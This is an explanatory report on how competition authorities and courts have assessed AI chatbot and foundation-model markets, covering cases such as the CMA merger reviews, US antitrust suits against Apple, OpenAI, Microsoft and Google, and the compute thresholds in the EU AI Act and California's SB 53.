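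Once the CMA had jurisdiction, it had to decide whether customers would lose a rival that had put pressure on Microsoft. Web visits are weak evidence of this because they don't record which chatbot a user would choose next. Character.ai had more visits than Copilot, but people use it largely to talk to invented characters, so it may be a poor substitute for a chatbot that answers questions about the web. A small chatbot can also be a close rival if it is about to release something that others can't match. The CMA thought that shares at one moment were unlikely to reflect competition among companies that kept launching new features, so it used the figures only to show that Pi was small and was not catching up. It also collected monthly user counts, but they left out some important companies.

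### Why the authority cleared the deal

Inflection promoted Pi as a chatbot with high "emotional intelligence", meaning that it responded well to a user's mood. Pi's general ability was also broadly comparable to that of many competitors. The CMA looked for signs that other companies had responded to either quality and found very few. Microsoft regularly tracked other rivals in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection. Several competitors said they didn't know Inflection well enough to judge it, and others called it one of many. The CMA concluded that rivals could readily copy Pi's features if consumers came to value them.

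The authority asked competitors to rank the ten leading chatbots in the UK, but most gave no scores. Besides Microsoft and Inflection, they most often mentioned OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. One respondent considered OpenAI and Google the main competitors, and another listed the same five companies as the leaders. The authority concluded that Inflection had faced competitive pressure from companies including Google, Anthropic, Character.ai and Mistral, but had put little pressure on Microsoft.

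The CMA examined foundation models separately because Inflection was in the early stages of planning an "AI studio" that would supply businesses with the same models that ran Pi. One potential customer told the CMA that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities, such as a distinct personality. Another thought nothing in Inflection's offer stood out. Microsoft's documents contained no sign that it was adjusting its own business products in response. The CMA also considered whether innovation might have made Inflection a stronger rival, but judged that it would probably have struggled to keep up.

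This part of the decision gives no market shares. Microsoft had said that figures for foundation models were extremely difficult to estimate because nobody systematically tracks revenue, usage or user numbers. The clearance therefore depends on evidence about one weak competitor. The published version also redacts many company names, so readers can't identify all the rivals that officials considered.

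In merger review, authorities assess how much a deal would change competition. Removing the tenth-largest chatbot changes little, even if the largest has more than 60 percent of visits. The clearance therefore does not show that the chatbot market is competitive. The deal would have been cleared on the same evidence even if ChatGPT dominated the market completely.

Inflection also shows how poorly the measures that safety regulators use can track competitive importance. In November 2023 the company announced that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with about $10^{25}$ operations, roughly the EU's compute threshold. Ten months later the CMA described the company as a "peripheral competitor".

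### What the CMA later found about OpenAI

The CMA was still investigating how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI when it grouped the two companies together. It had opened the investigation in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. Officials suspected that Microsoft's part in Altman's return showed it had gained more power over OpenAI.

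UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy, the next is the practical ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling legal interest. A move to a higher level can be a merger even if no business changes hands. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (March 2025) concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion but had no right to appoint a director. OpenAI had also become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. In January 2025, the two companies relaxed Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI announced Stargate, a $100 billion joint venture with other investors to build data centres.

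This is consistent with the Inflection decision, because material influence is enough to treat two companies as one business for merger purposes. However, the number of competitors then depends on the purpose of the count. Officials counted OpenAI and Microsoft as a single supplier when they measured chatbot visits in 2024, but a safety rule that places duties on whoever trains a model could still treat them as two developers.

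By 2025 the CMA could no longer review the influence Microsoft had acquired over OpenAI in 2019, because the deadline had passed. The CMA normally has four months to review a completed merger after the deal becomes public. It hadn't investigated in 2019 partly because OpenAI was not selling any products in the UK, and OpenAI became commercially important only after the deadline.

When officials opened the case, they worried that if Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it might keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies and software makers. Customers widely regarded those models as the best available, and Microsoft had strong positions in cloud computing, office software and operating systems. Officials also worried that OpenAI bought so much computing power that its choice of supplier could affect competition among cloud companies. The CMA never decided whether these worries were justified,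 because no new merger had taken place. It said that closing the case was not a finding that there were no competition concerns.

### Three more cases that ended at jurisdiction

The CMA closed its cases on Mistral and Anthropic without assessing competition either, though for different reasons.

| Deal | Closed | Why the CMA could not proceed | What it left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft / Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft could not materially influence Mistral | Effects on competition |
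| Amazon / Anthropic | September 2024 | Too little UK turnover and too small a combined share | Whether Amazon had influence; effects on competition |
| Alphabet / Anthropic | November 2024 | Google could not materially influence Anthropic | Whether their combined share was large enough; effects on competition |
| Microsoft / OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but not control | Whether their combined share was large enough; effects on competition |

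Mistral, a French developer, had agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to sell its models there. Microsoft also gave Mistral a loan convertible into shares. The law firm Linklaters reports that the stake would have been below 1 percent, and that officials did not think the commercial agreements made Mistral dependent on Microsoft. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* adds that Microsoft would have had no board seat or special veto. The case established that supplying a developer with computing power can amount to influence if the developer comes to depend on it.

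Amazon's investment in Anthropic was much larger, at $4 billion. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) considered various descriptions of what the two companies supplied and ways of measuring it. None produced a combined UK share of 25 percent, and Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon's rights to advise Anthropic's management and its role as the main supplier of computing gave it influence over Anthropic.

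The same flexible test was met in Microsoft's case a few weeks earlier, because visits to ChatGPT brought the combined share far above 25 percent. Officials found no equally popular product to count for Amazon and Anthropic. Claude had less than 5 percent of UK chatbot visits in February 2024, according to the Inflection data.

Two months after closing the Amazon case, the CMA described Claude and Google's Gemini as "two of the leading" foundation models in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It considered whether the companies might meet the share of supply test because they both offered leading models. A category such as "leading foundation models" would be based on capability, and is the closest any of the five UK cases came to the kind of list a safety regulator would make. The CMA never decided whether such a category would work. It had already found that Google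 had no voting shares in Anthropic and no seat on its board, and had seen no sign that Google carried special weight in Anthropic's decisions. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and Anthropic bought computing from both Google and Amazon, which made it less dependent on either.

The Amazon decision shows that Anthropic's UK business was small in 2023 and 2024, and the Mistral and Google decisions show that those investments carried little control. None of the three decisions is evidence that the market is competitive.

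### What other authorities have found

German and EU officials agreed with the CMA that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but neither could review it. Seven EU member states had asked the European Commission to take the case. In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that the Commission cannot accept such requests from countries that lack the power to review a deal themselves, and the seven states then withdrew theirs. Germany's Bundeskartellamt decided in November 2024 that Inflection had too little activity in Germany for it to review the deal. The Commission also considered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission saw no need for a formal investigation because the arrangement fell short of a takeover.

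The US Federal Trade Commission studied AI partnerships without needing to treat them as mergers. It ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information, and its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025. The report covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate deals with Anthropic. In return for their investment, the cloud companies received shares of revenue or equity and certain rights over the developers. The developers also agreed to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services.

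FTC staff warned that these arrangements could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing power and skilled workers, raise the cost of switching cloud providers, and give the cloud companies technical and business information that their rivals lack. The staff did not define a relevant market or find that any company had broken the law.

European studies have also concentrated on what developers need to build models. A European Commission policy brief of September 2024 on generative AI and virtual worlds identified data, AI chips, cloud computing and skilled workers as inputs that could become bottlenecks. In a June 2024 opinion, France's Autorité de la concurrence pointed to the industry's dependence on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI work on Nvidia's processors. Developers who switch chip suppliers may have to rewrite their code, so even a cheaper rival chip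 can be a poor substitute. *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the French authority described its separate investigation into Nvidia's conduct as almost complete.

The number of competitors can also depend on which layer of the industry officials examine. In an October 2025 market study, the Competition Commission of India reported that far more start-ups build AI applications than foundation models. A count of "AI companies" in India would therefore consist mostly of businesses that use models, and would be a poor measure of how many organisations can make them.

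Authorities have acted more forcefully where a company controlled a route to customers. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend contract terms that would have kept rival general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp. The European Commission opened an investigation the same month. Italian officials thought Meta could use its power in messaging to harm competition in chatbot services, where it offered Meta AI. That concern could arise however many developers offered chatbots, because Meta could shut all its rivals out of WhatsApp at once.

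### Nvidia and Hugging Face

The largest recent inquiry of this kind is also about distribution. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models and datasets, mostly for free. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion (Euronews, *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

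The US Department of Justice is asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to a Reuters story based on two unnamed people and cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not what officials were asking. Nvidia has promised to keep the Hugging Face site open and says that Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip companies.

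Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face mainly distributes models, so adding their market shares would be of little use. Officials would need to define one market for AI chips and another for places to find and share models. They would have to ask whether developers could move to alternatives such as GitHub, Alibaba's ModelScope or the model catalogues of cloud companies. Moving the files is easy, but a site where developers already look for models may be hard to replace.

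The possible harm is that Nvidia could use its position in one market to gain an advantage in the other. For example, it could make Hugging Face's tools work best on its own chips, or make models tuned for a competitor's chips less prominent on the site. It might also learn early which models were becoming popular. Whether Nvidia would gain from this depends on how many users would leave the site in response. The concern remains even with many open-weight developers, because many of them reach their users through Hugging Face.

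Authorities differ in how easily they can review such a deal. US law depends mainly on the price, so a purchase of this size needs clearance however little the target earns. The EU's ordinary thresholds require at least two of the companies to each have EU turnover above €250 million, or above €100 million under an alternative set of conditions. Hugging Face gives most of its service away, and its revenue is probably too small to meet either threshold.

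A member state that can review the deal under its own law could still refer it to the Commission. Italy did so in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, a small company whose software divides AI work among chips. The Commission concluded that Nvidia probably held a dominant position in graphics processors for data centres, but approved the purchase because customers could still choose other software. Germany could also make a referral, since it can review purchases above €400 million if the target has substantial operations there.

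Since January 2025, the UK's CMA has been able to review some deals between companies that don't compete. One company must have at least a 33 percent share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other must have a sufficient connection to the UK. Nvidia would probably meet the share and turnover thresholds through its chips. The older 25 percent test would be harder to use because it requires both companies to supply the same type of product.

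The Justice Department is also examining an Nvidia deal that resembles Microsoft's with Inflection. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from the chip company Groq and hired its top executives, and officials want to know whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid a merger review, Stan reports. Nvidia has also discussed buying Reflection AI, which develops open models, or investing more in it. A purchase would raise more familiar questions about overlapping products, because Nvidia releases open models too.

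### Do authorities find many competing models?

People who think AI is competitive sometimes cite the authorities' own work. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, told the CMA that Amazon's deal with Anthropic could do little harm because the CMA had identified "over 300 competitors" in foundation models. That number is hard to reconcile with the CMA's decisions, which name about half a dozen important rivals. It may be a count of models rather than companies, and one developer can release dozens of models.

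Some of the strongest statements about competition in these documents also come from the companies under review. In the Inflection case, Microsoft described model developers as facing increasing pressure from new entrants. Some of its competitors called the chatbot market dynamic and highly competitive. The CMA recorded these views and agreed that a variety of organisations were developing a wide range of models. However, it concluded only that losing Inflection would not substantially reduce competition, because enough stronger rivals remained.

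That finding is evidence that several companies could supply what Inflection supplied in 2024. It doesn't show how many companies could then match OpenAI's best model, because officials had no reason to ask. It is also more than two years old and predates the rapid growth of Chinese open-weight models.

The authority made no finding about competition in the other four UK cases. It examined the market and found it healthy only once, for a company with a very small share, so counting all five cases as clearances would be misleading.

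The authorities' warnings mostly concern the companies that supply or distribute models. In its OpenAI decision, the CMA cited provisional findings from its separate investigation of cloud computing, which treated specialised computing for AI as a separate market where Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had strong positions. The investigation's final report, in July 2025, concluded that competition in UK cloud services was not working well. In a 2024 update to its work on foundation models, the CMA also described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

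These warnings can be correct even if many models compete. Anthropic's Claude competes with Google's Gemini, but Anthropic rents Google's chips, sells through Google's cloud and has Google as a shareholder. Google therefore earns money whether a customer chooses Claude or Gemini.

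## The AI markets argued over in US courts

The CMA was able to leave the boundary of the chatbot market open, but a plaintiff who accuses a company of monopolising a market has to define that market. A narrow definition usually makes the company's share look larger.

Two private lawsuits define markets for AI products. In August 2025 X and xAI, both controlled by Elon Musk, sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that built ChatGPT into the iPhone. X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges a market for generative AI chatbots. Two months later, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over its contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. The *Class Action Complaint* (2025) by their law firm, Bathaee Dunne, alleges a "Consumer Generative AI Market".

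In the US government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta defined the markets and ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements sold with search results. Google has long had nearly 90 percent of the US search market, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*. Chatbots became important when Mehta chose remedies, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains why the remedies cover them.

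| Case | Products in the market | Products left out | Position of OpenAI or Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI (alleged) | General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok | Search engines, coding assistants, image-only tools, scripted and single-industry chatbots | OpenAI: at least 80 percent |
| Bryant v. Microsoft (alleged) | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek | Open-source models running on a user's own computer | OpenAI: 60.4 or 82.65 percent |
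| United States v. Google (decided) | General search engines such as Google and Bing | Chatbots, although the remedies cover them | Google: nearly 90 percent |

### X and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI

Apple and OpenAI announced in June 2024 that they would connect ChatGPT to the iPhone's operating system, including its voice assistant, Siri. X Corp. and xAI allege that the deal is exclusive and gives ChatGPT access to requests from hundreds of millions of iPhones. Developers can use such requests to improve their models, and better models attract more users. X and xAI say the deal therefore keeps rivals such as xAI's Grok from growing large enough to compete. They also accuse Apple of ranking rival chatbots lower in its App Store and delaying their updates.

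Their proposed market contains chatbots that can respond to almost any request. They leave out image generators such as Midjourney because these can't answer questions, and coding assistants because these serve a single purpose. They leave out search engines because chatbots can also plan a trip, teach someone to code or offer emotional support.

These are real differences between the products, but the hypothetical monopolist test depends on how many customers would leave if the price rose. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for programming could switch to a dedicated coding assistant. X and xAI state in one sentence, without figures, that a chatbot monopolist could raise its price without losing customers to search engines or other tools. Their better evidence is an OpenAI strategy document that refers to an "AI chatbot space", since internal documents often show which companies a business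 regards as rivals. They also quote ChatGPT's answers about what a chatbot is, which are much weaker evidence.

The CMA treated consumer chatbots as a worldwide market. X and xAI prefer a US market, arguing that Americans don't know foreign brands and that foreign chatbots work less well in English. DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's US App Store in January 2025, which is evidence against both points. The choice between a US and a worldwide market may not matter much to the case, because X and xAI offer a worldwide market as an alternative and allege a similar share for ChatGPT there.

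That share depends on what they count. They put ChatGPT at around 80 percent of US chatbot use on the web and close to 90 percent on mobile phones. They also allege that people have spent 30 times as much in the ChatGPT app as in all rival chatbot apps combined, or about 97 percent of the total. App spending leaves out people who use a chatbot for free, and would miss a chatbot sold as part of a larger product, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Office. ChatGPT's share of UK visits in the CMA's 2024 figures was lower than any of these.

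X and xAI also cite OpenAI documents that they say show a plan to double the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription over four years. They argue that only a company with market power could plan this. Doubling in four years is about 19 percent a year, far more than the 5 or 10 percent in the usual test. But the plan doesn't show that customers would accept the increase, and a much better product could justify a higher price even in a competitive market.

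Apple replied in a filing on September 30, 2025 that it had done nothing wrong by choosing OpenAI first. Its lawyers wrote that it was "widely known" that Apple intended to work with other chatbots too (Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025)). Both defendants also denied that the deal was exclusive and pointed out that iPhone users can reach other chatbots through apps and browsers, according to Particle.news' *Judge Lets Musk’s X/xAI Antitrust Case Against Apple and OpenAI Proceed*. These objections are mainly about the deal's effect, and they could succeed even if chatbots are a relevant market and OpenAI has 80 percent of it, because X and xAI must also prove that the defendants harmed competition.

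On November 13, 2025, Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reports that he gave no reasons in his written order. CTV News adds that he warned against treating the order as a judgment on the merits and left factual disputes for later. At that stage a US judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling is not evidence for the 80 percent figure.

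X and xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, settled with Apple in September 2026 but kept their claims against OpenAI. Neither side disclosed the terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). OpenAI demanded to see the settlement, arguing that it might undermine the remaining claims, and Judge Pittman ordered the companies to give him a copy to read in private (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He then ruled that the settlement was irrelevant to the case against OpenAI and that OpenAI could not have it (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

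None of these rulings settled whether generative AI chatbots are a relevant market. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case in March 2027, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (凤凰网, 2026), which cites Reuters.

### Bryant v. Microsoft

The subscribers' case is about computing, which every chatbot needs. OpenAI had agreed to buy its computing only from Microsoft, which was selling a competing chatbot, Copilot. Bathaee Dunne allege that Microsoft used this contract to limit how much computing OpenAI could get. They say OpenAI then had too few chips to answer everyone's requests, so it had to charge subscribers more or offer them less for the same price. On this theory, restricting computing is equivalent to restricting output.

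The subscribers point to several shortages in early 2025. OpenAI delayed its GPT-4.5 model in February and at first offered it only to customers paying $200 a month. In March it limited how many images people could make. Altman blamed a lack of chips both times. The subscribers say the price of OpenAI's tokens immediately fell by as much as 80 percent when Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing from Google in June 2025, and they call this a natural experiment.

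Other explanations are possible. Nvidia's chips were scarce for everyone, and the subscribers' own complaint describes how Musk diverted chips from his car company Tesla to X and xAI. The CMA found that Microsoft and OpenAI had already relaxed their exclusive arrangement in January 2025, before both shortages, although the subscribers say that OpenAI still needed Microsoft's permission to buy elsewhere. Prices were also falling across the industry, at a rate that Demirer and colleagues estimate would cut them by 80 percent in under six months.

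The price evidence also covers the tokens that software developers buy, not the ChatGPT Plus subscriptions that the plaintiffs bought, which cost about $20 a month throughout. The plaintiffs argue that a shortage of computing gave them slower answers, weaker models and missing features. To calculate damages, a court would have to estimate how good ChatGPT would have been without the contract.

Their market consists of cloud-based AI models that people use through an app or website. It excludes open-source models that people run on their own computers, because such models are slower and generally not "frontier models". This is close to a capability boundary, but the main distinction is where the model runs. DeepSeek's open-weight models count when DeepSeek hosts them. Perplexity also counts, but a safety regulator looking for large training runs would probably leave it out, because Perplexity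 adapts other companies' foundation models instead of training its own from scratch.

The list of seven products omits Meta AI, though nothing in the definition obviously excludes it. In their complaint, the subscribers count coding with tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code as a use within their market, while X and xAI exclude coding assistants from theirs.

The subscribers limit their market to the United States because distant data centres respond slowly and US export controls restrict the chips available abroad. They conclude that products hosted in other countries don't compete with American ones. Yet they also describe the Chinese company DeepSeek as the entrant whose low prices showed that OpenAI's were high. Both claims can be true only if DeepSeek serves its American users from US data centres.

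They give two estimates of market shares from the summer of 2025:

| Company | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 82.65% | 60.4% |
| Microsoft | 4.59% | 14.1% |
| Google | 2.19% | 13.5% |
| Perplexity | 8.03% | 6.5% |
| Anthropic | 0.91% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek | 1.63% | 0.4% |
| xAI | Not listed | 0.6% |

The resulting HHIs are about 6,900 and 4,084, both far above the US threshold for high concentration. The estimates come from two different companies, so the gap doesn't mean that OpenAI lost 22 percentage points of market share in a month. Google's share is six times as large in one estimate as in the other, and OpenAI's rivals rank in a different order. The data show that OpenAI led by a wide margin, but not how strong any particular rival was.

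In December 2025 Microsoft asked the court to end the case. It called the claims devoid of fact and economic sense and said the subscribers were trying to avoid an arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms of use, according to Riley (2025), in *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*. The subscribers opposed Microsoft's requests in January 2026, the latest step listed in Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. If Judge P. Casey Pitts sends the dispute to arbitration, he may never have to decide whether the subscribers' alleged market exists.

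In May 2026, a California jury rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, but an order in July could allow the court to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft over their alliance (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

### United States v. Google

Mehta found that chatbots and search engines overlap only partly. Witnesses from both Google and OpenAI compared the two to a Venn diagram. People use both to get information, but they also use chatbots to write code or make images, and search engines to reach a particular website. Nearly 12 percent of Google searches are for a particular website, and chatbots seldom handle such searches.

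The evidence that chatbots were taking users from Google was mixed. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Google's tracking suggested that its Gemini app had not yet diverted many searches, and US searches on Google had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since it began putting AI-written summaries above its results. Mehta concluded that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines but might threaten Google's dominance later.

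This partial overlap does not disprove X and xAI's claim that search engines are outside the chatbot market. Cue's evidence concerns people leaving search for chatbots, while X and xAI's market definition depends on how many people would leave chatbots for search if chatbots became more expensive or worse. Many people might leave search for chatbots but few might switch back, particularly if they had come to rely on chatbots for things a search engine can't do.

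Google argued that the remedies should not cover chatbots, because they were outside the markets it had monopolised and had played no part in the liability case. Mehta rejected this argument, citing the government's earlier case against Microsoft. The court in that case had found that Microsoft illegally protected its Windows monopoly from middleware, software that could let programs run on several operating systems. The court extended part of the remedy to network servers because they could do a similar job and had a reasonable chance of weakening Microsoft's monopoly. Mehta thought the same reasoning applied to chatbots.

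He had been stricter in 2024 with Branch, which made a tool for searching within phone apps. The government argued that Google's contracts had held back such technologies, but Branch's chief executive said its product did not overlap with web search. A product outside the relevant market can therefore still affect the remedy, but only if there is evidence that it could threaten the monopoly.

The remedies prohibit Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google must also share some search data with "qualified competitors" and supply them with search results. The government's draft defined a competitor as a company that provides, or might provide, search or search advertising. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity might not have qualified, so Mehta added providers of generative AI products to the definition. These providers must still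 show that they plan to compete in or with the search markets. OpenAI can therefore be Google's competitor under the remedies without belonging to the market that Google monopolizes.

Mehta also described generative AI as "highly competitive". New developers such as xAI and DeepSeek had quickly produced strong models, investors were supplying plenty of money, and no company kept a clear lead in quality for long. A few paragraphs later he recorded OpenAI's calculation that it had about 85 percent of the US market in December 2024, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for Claude. Those shares give an HHI of about 7,300, four times the threshold for high concentration.

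Both findings can be right, because Mehta mostly described the quality of models and how easily new ones appear, while OpenAI's figure is about existing customers. He did not define a relevant market for chatbots or decide whether OpenAI had market power, because OpenAI was not on trial. X and xAI cite an OpenAI executive's testimony that gives the same 85 percent figure. OpenAI could respond with the evidence of rapid entry.

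The opinion also contains figures that show how much leaving out one product can change OpenAI's share. In March 2025 Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with more than 200 million for Meta AI, 140 million for Gemini, 75 million for Grok, 50 million for DeepSeek and 30 million for Perplexity. ChatGPT had about 71 percent of that total, or about 80 percent without Meta AI, which the subscribers suing Microsoft leave out of their market.

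The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) entered a six-year final judgment against Google on December 5. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

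## How safety rules identify frontier developers

Lawmakers have mostly chosen tests that developers can apply to themselves, because a developer needs to know whether a safety law covers it before it trains a model. In antitrust, by contrast, lawyers can spend years arguing about where a market ends. The safety tests are based on how much compute went into a model, what the model has been shown to do, or how large the developer is. Compute is the main test in the European, American and Korean laws. California and New York also use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Capability matters mostly in the EU and in developers' own safety policies.

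### Estimating training compute

The compute needed to train a language model depends mostly on how many parameters it has and how many tokens of text it processes. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. With $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is therefore

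$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D.$$

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this estimate for large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

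and one with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The 405-billion-parameter model is close to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. The trillion-parameter model is hypothetical.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they send each token through only part of the network, and only that part counts towards $P$. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same text would take $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a twentieth as much. A model's advertised parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether it crosses a threshold.

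The formula also omits some compute that the law counts. Under the EU guidelines, developers must include the compute used for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and for generating private synthetic data (training text written by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a separate "teacher" model.

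EU developers may choose their own estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. With an error of up to that size, the estimate for the 405-billion-parameter model would range from $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{25}$, which is between the two most important thresholds, $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$. The estimate for the trillion-parameter model could range from $8.4 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{26}$, so even if made in good faith, it could fall on either side of $10^{26}$.

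### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has a lower tier for general-purpose models. The Commission's working criterion is that the model was trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations and can either produce language or turn text into images or video. The criterion allows exceptions, both for models that meet it and for models that don't. A chess program isn't general-purpose, and neither is a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations that can only transcribe speech.

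The EU's nearest equivalent to a frontier developer is the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Such providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51* covers models with "high impact capabilities", and models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations are presumed to have them. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the version of 27 July keeps that threshold.

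The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. A notification can therefore arrive months before the model exists.

The provider may use the same notification to argue that its model doesn't belong in this tier. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while officials decide. The provider can show that the model's capabilities fall short of "those recorded in the most advanced models", the Act's standard for high-impact capabilities. Safeguards don't support the argument, because the Commission considers a risky model to be risky even when its safeguards are good.

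That definition is relative, and the Commission expects the level to rise over time. A company notifying it of a new 405-billion-parameter model today would have a much better argument than in 2024, when such a model was among the strongest available, even though the model would be equally able to help someone make a weapon in both years. A provider whose argument succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

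The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the size of the model and its training data, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of registered end-users. Officials presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. Designation still depends on what the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so a model that reaches 10,000 business users isn't automatically designated.

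The 10,000-user threshold is the closest the Act comes to the concerns of a competition authority, but it counts users rather than measuring market share. A model could reach the threshold with a tiny share of the market, or fall below it even if half the banks in Europe used the model. Officials don't need to consider what else those customers could buy.

The duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also applies them to a model used internally if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research may therefore be exempt. Developers of open-weight general-purpose models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

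A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that would take more than $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, far beyond most fine-tuning. So businesses that host or adapt open models will rarely count as frontier developers, though they can have a large share of sales.

The duties began in August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand access to a model, fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or have the model withdrawn. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*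 that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at tasks and rewards good ones.

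A frontier developer is one that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run, whether the model is for sale or for internal use. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish some information when they release a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a material chance that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1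 billion in damage.

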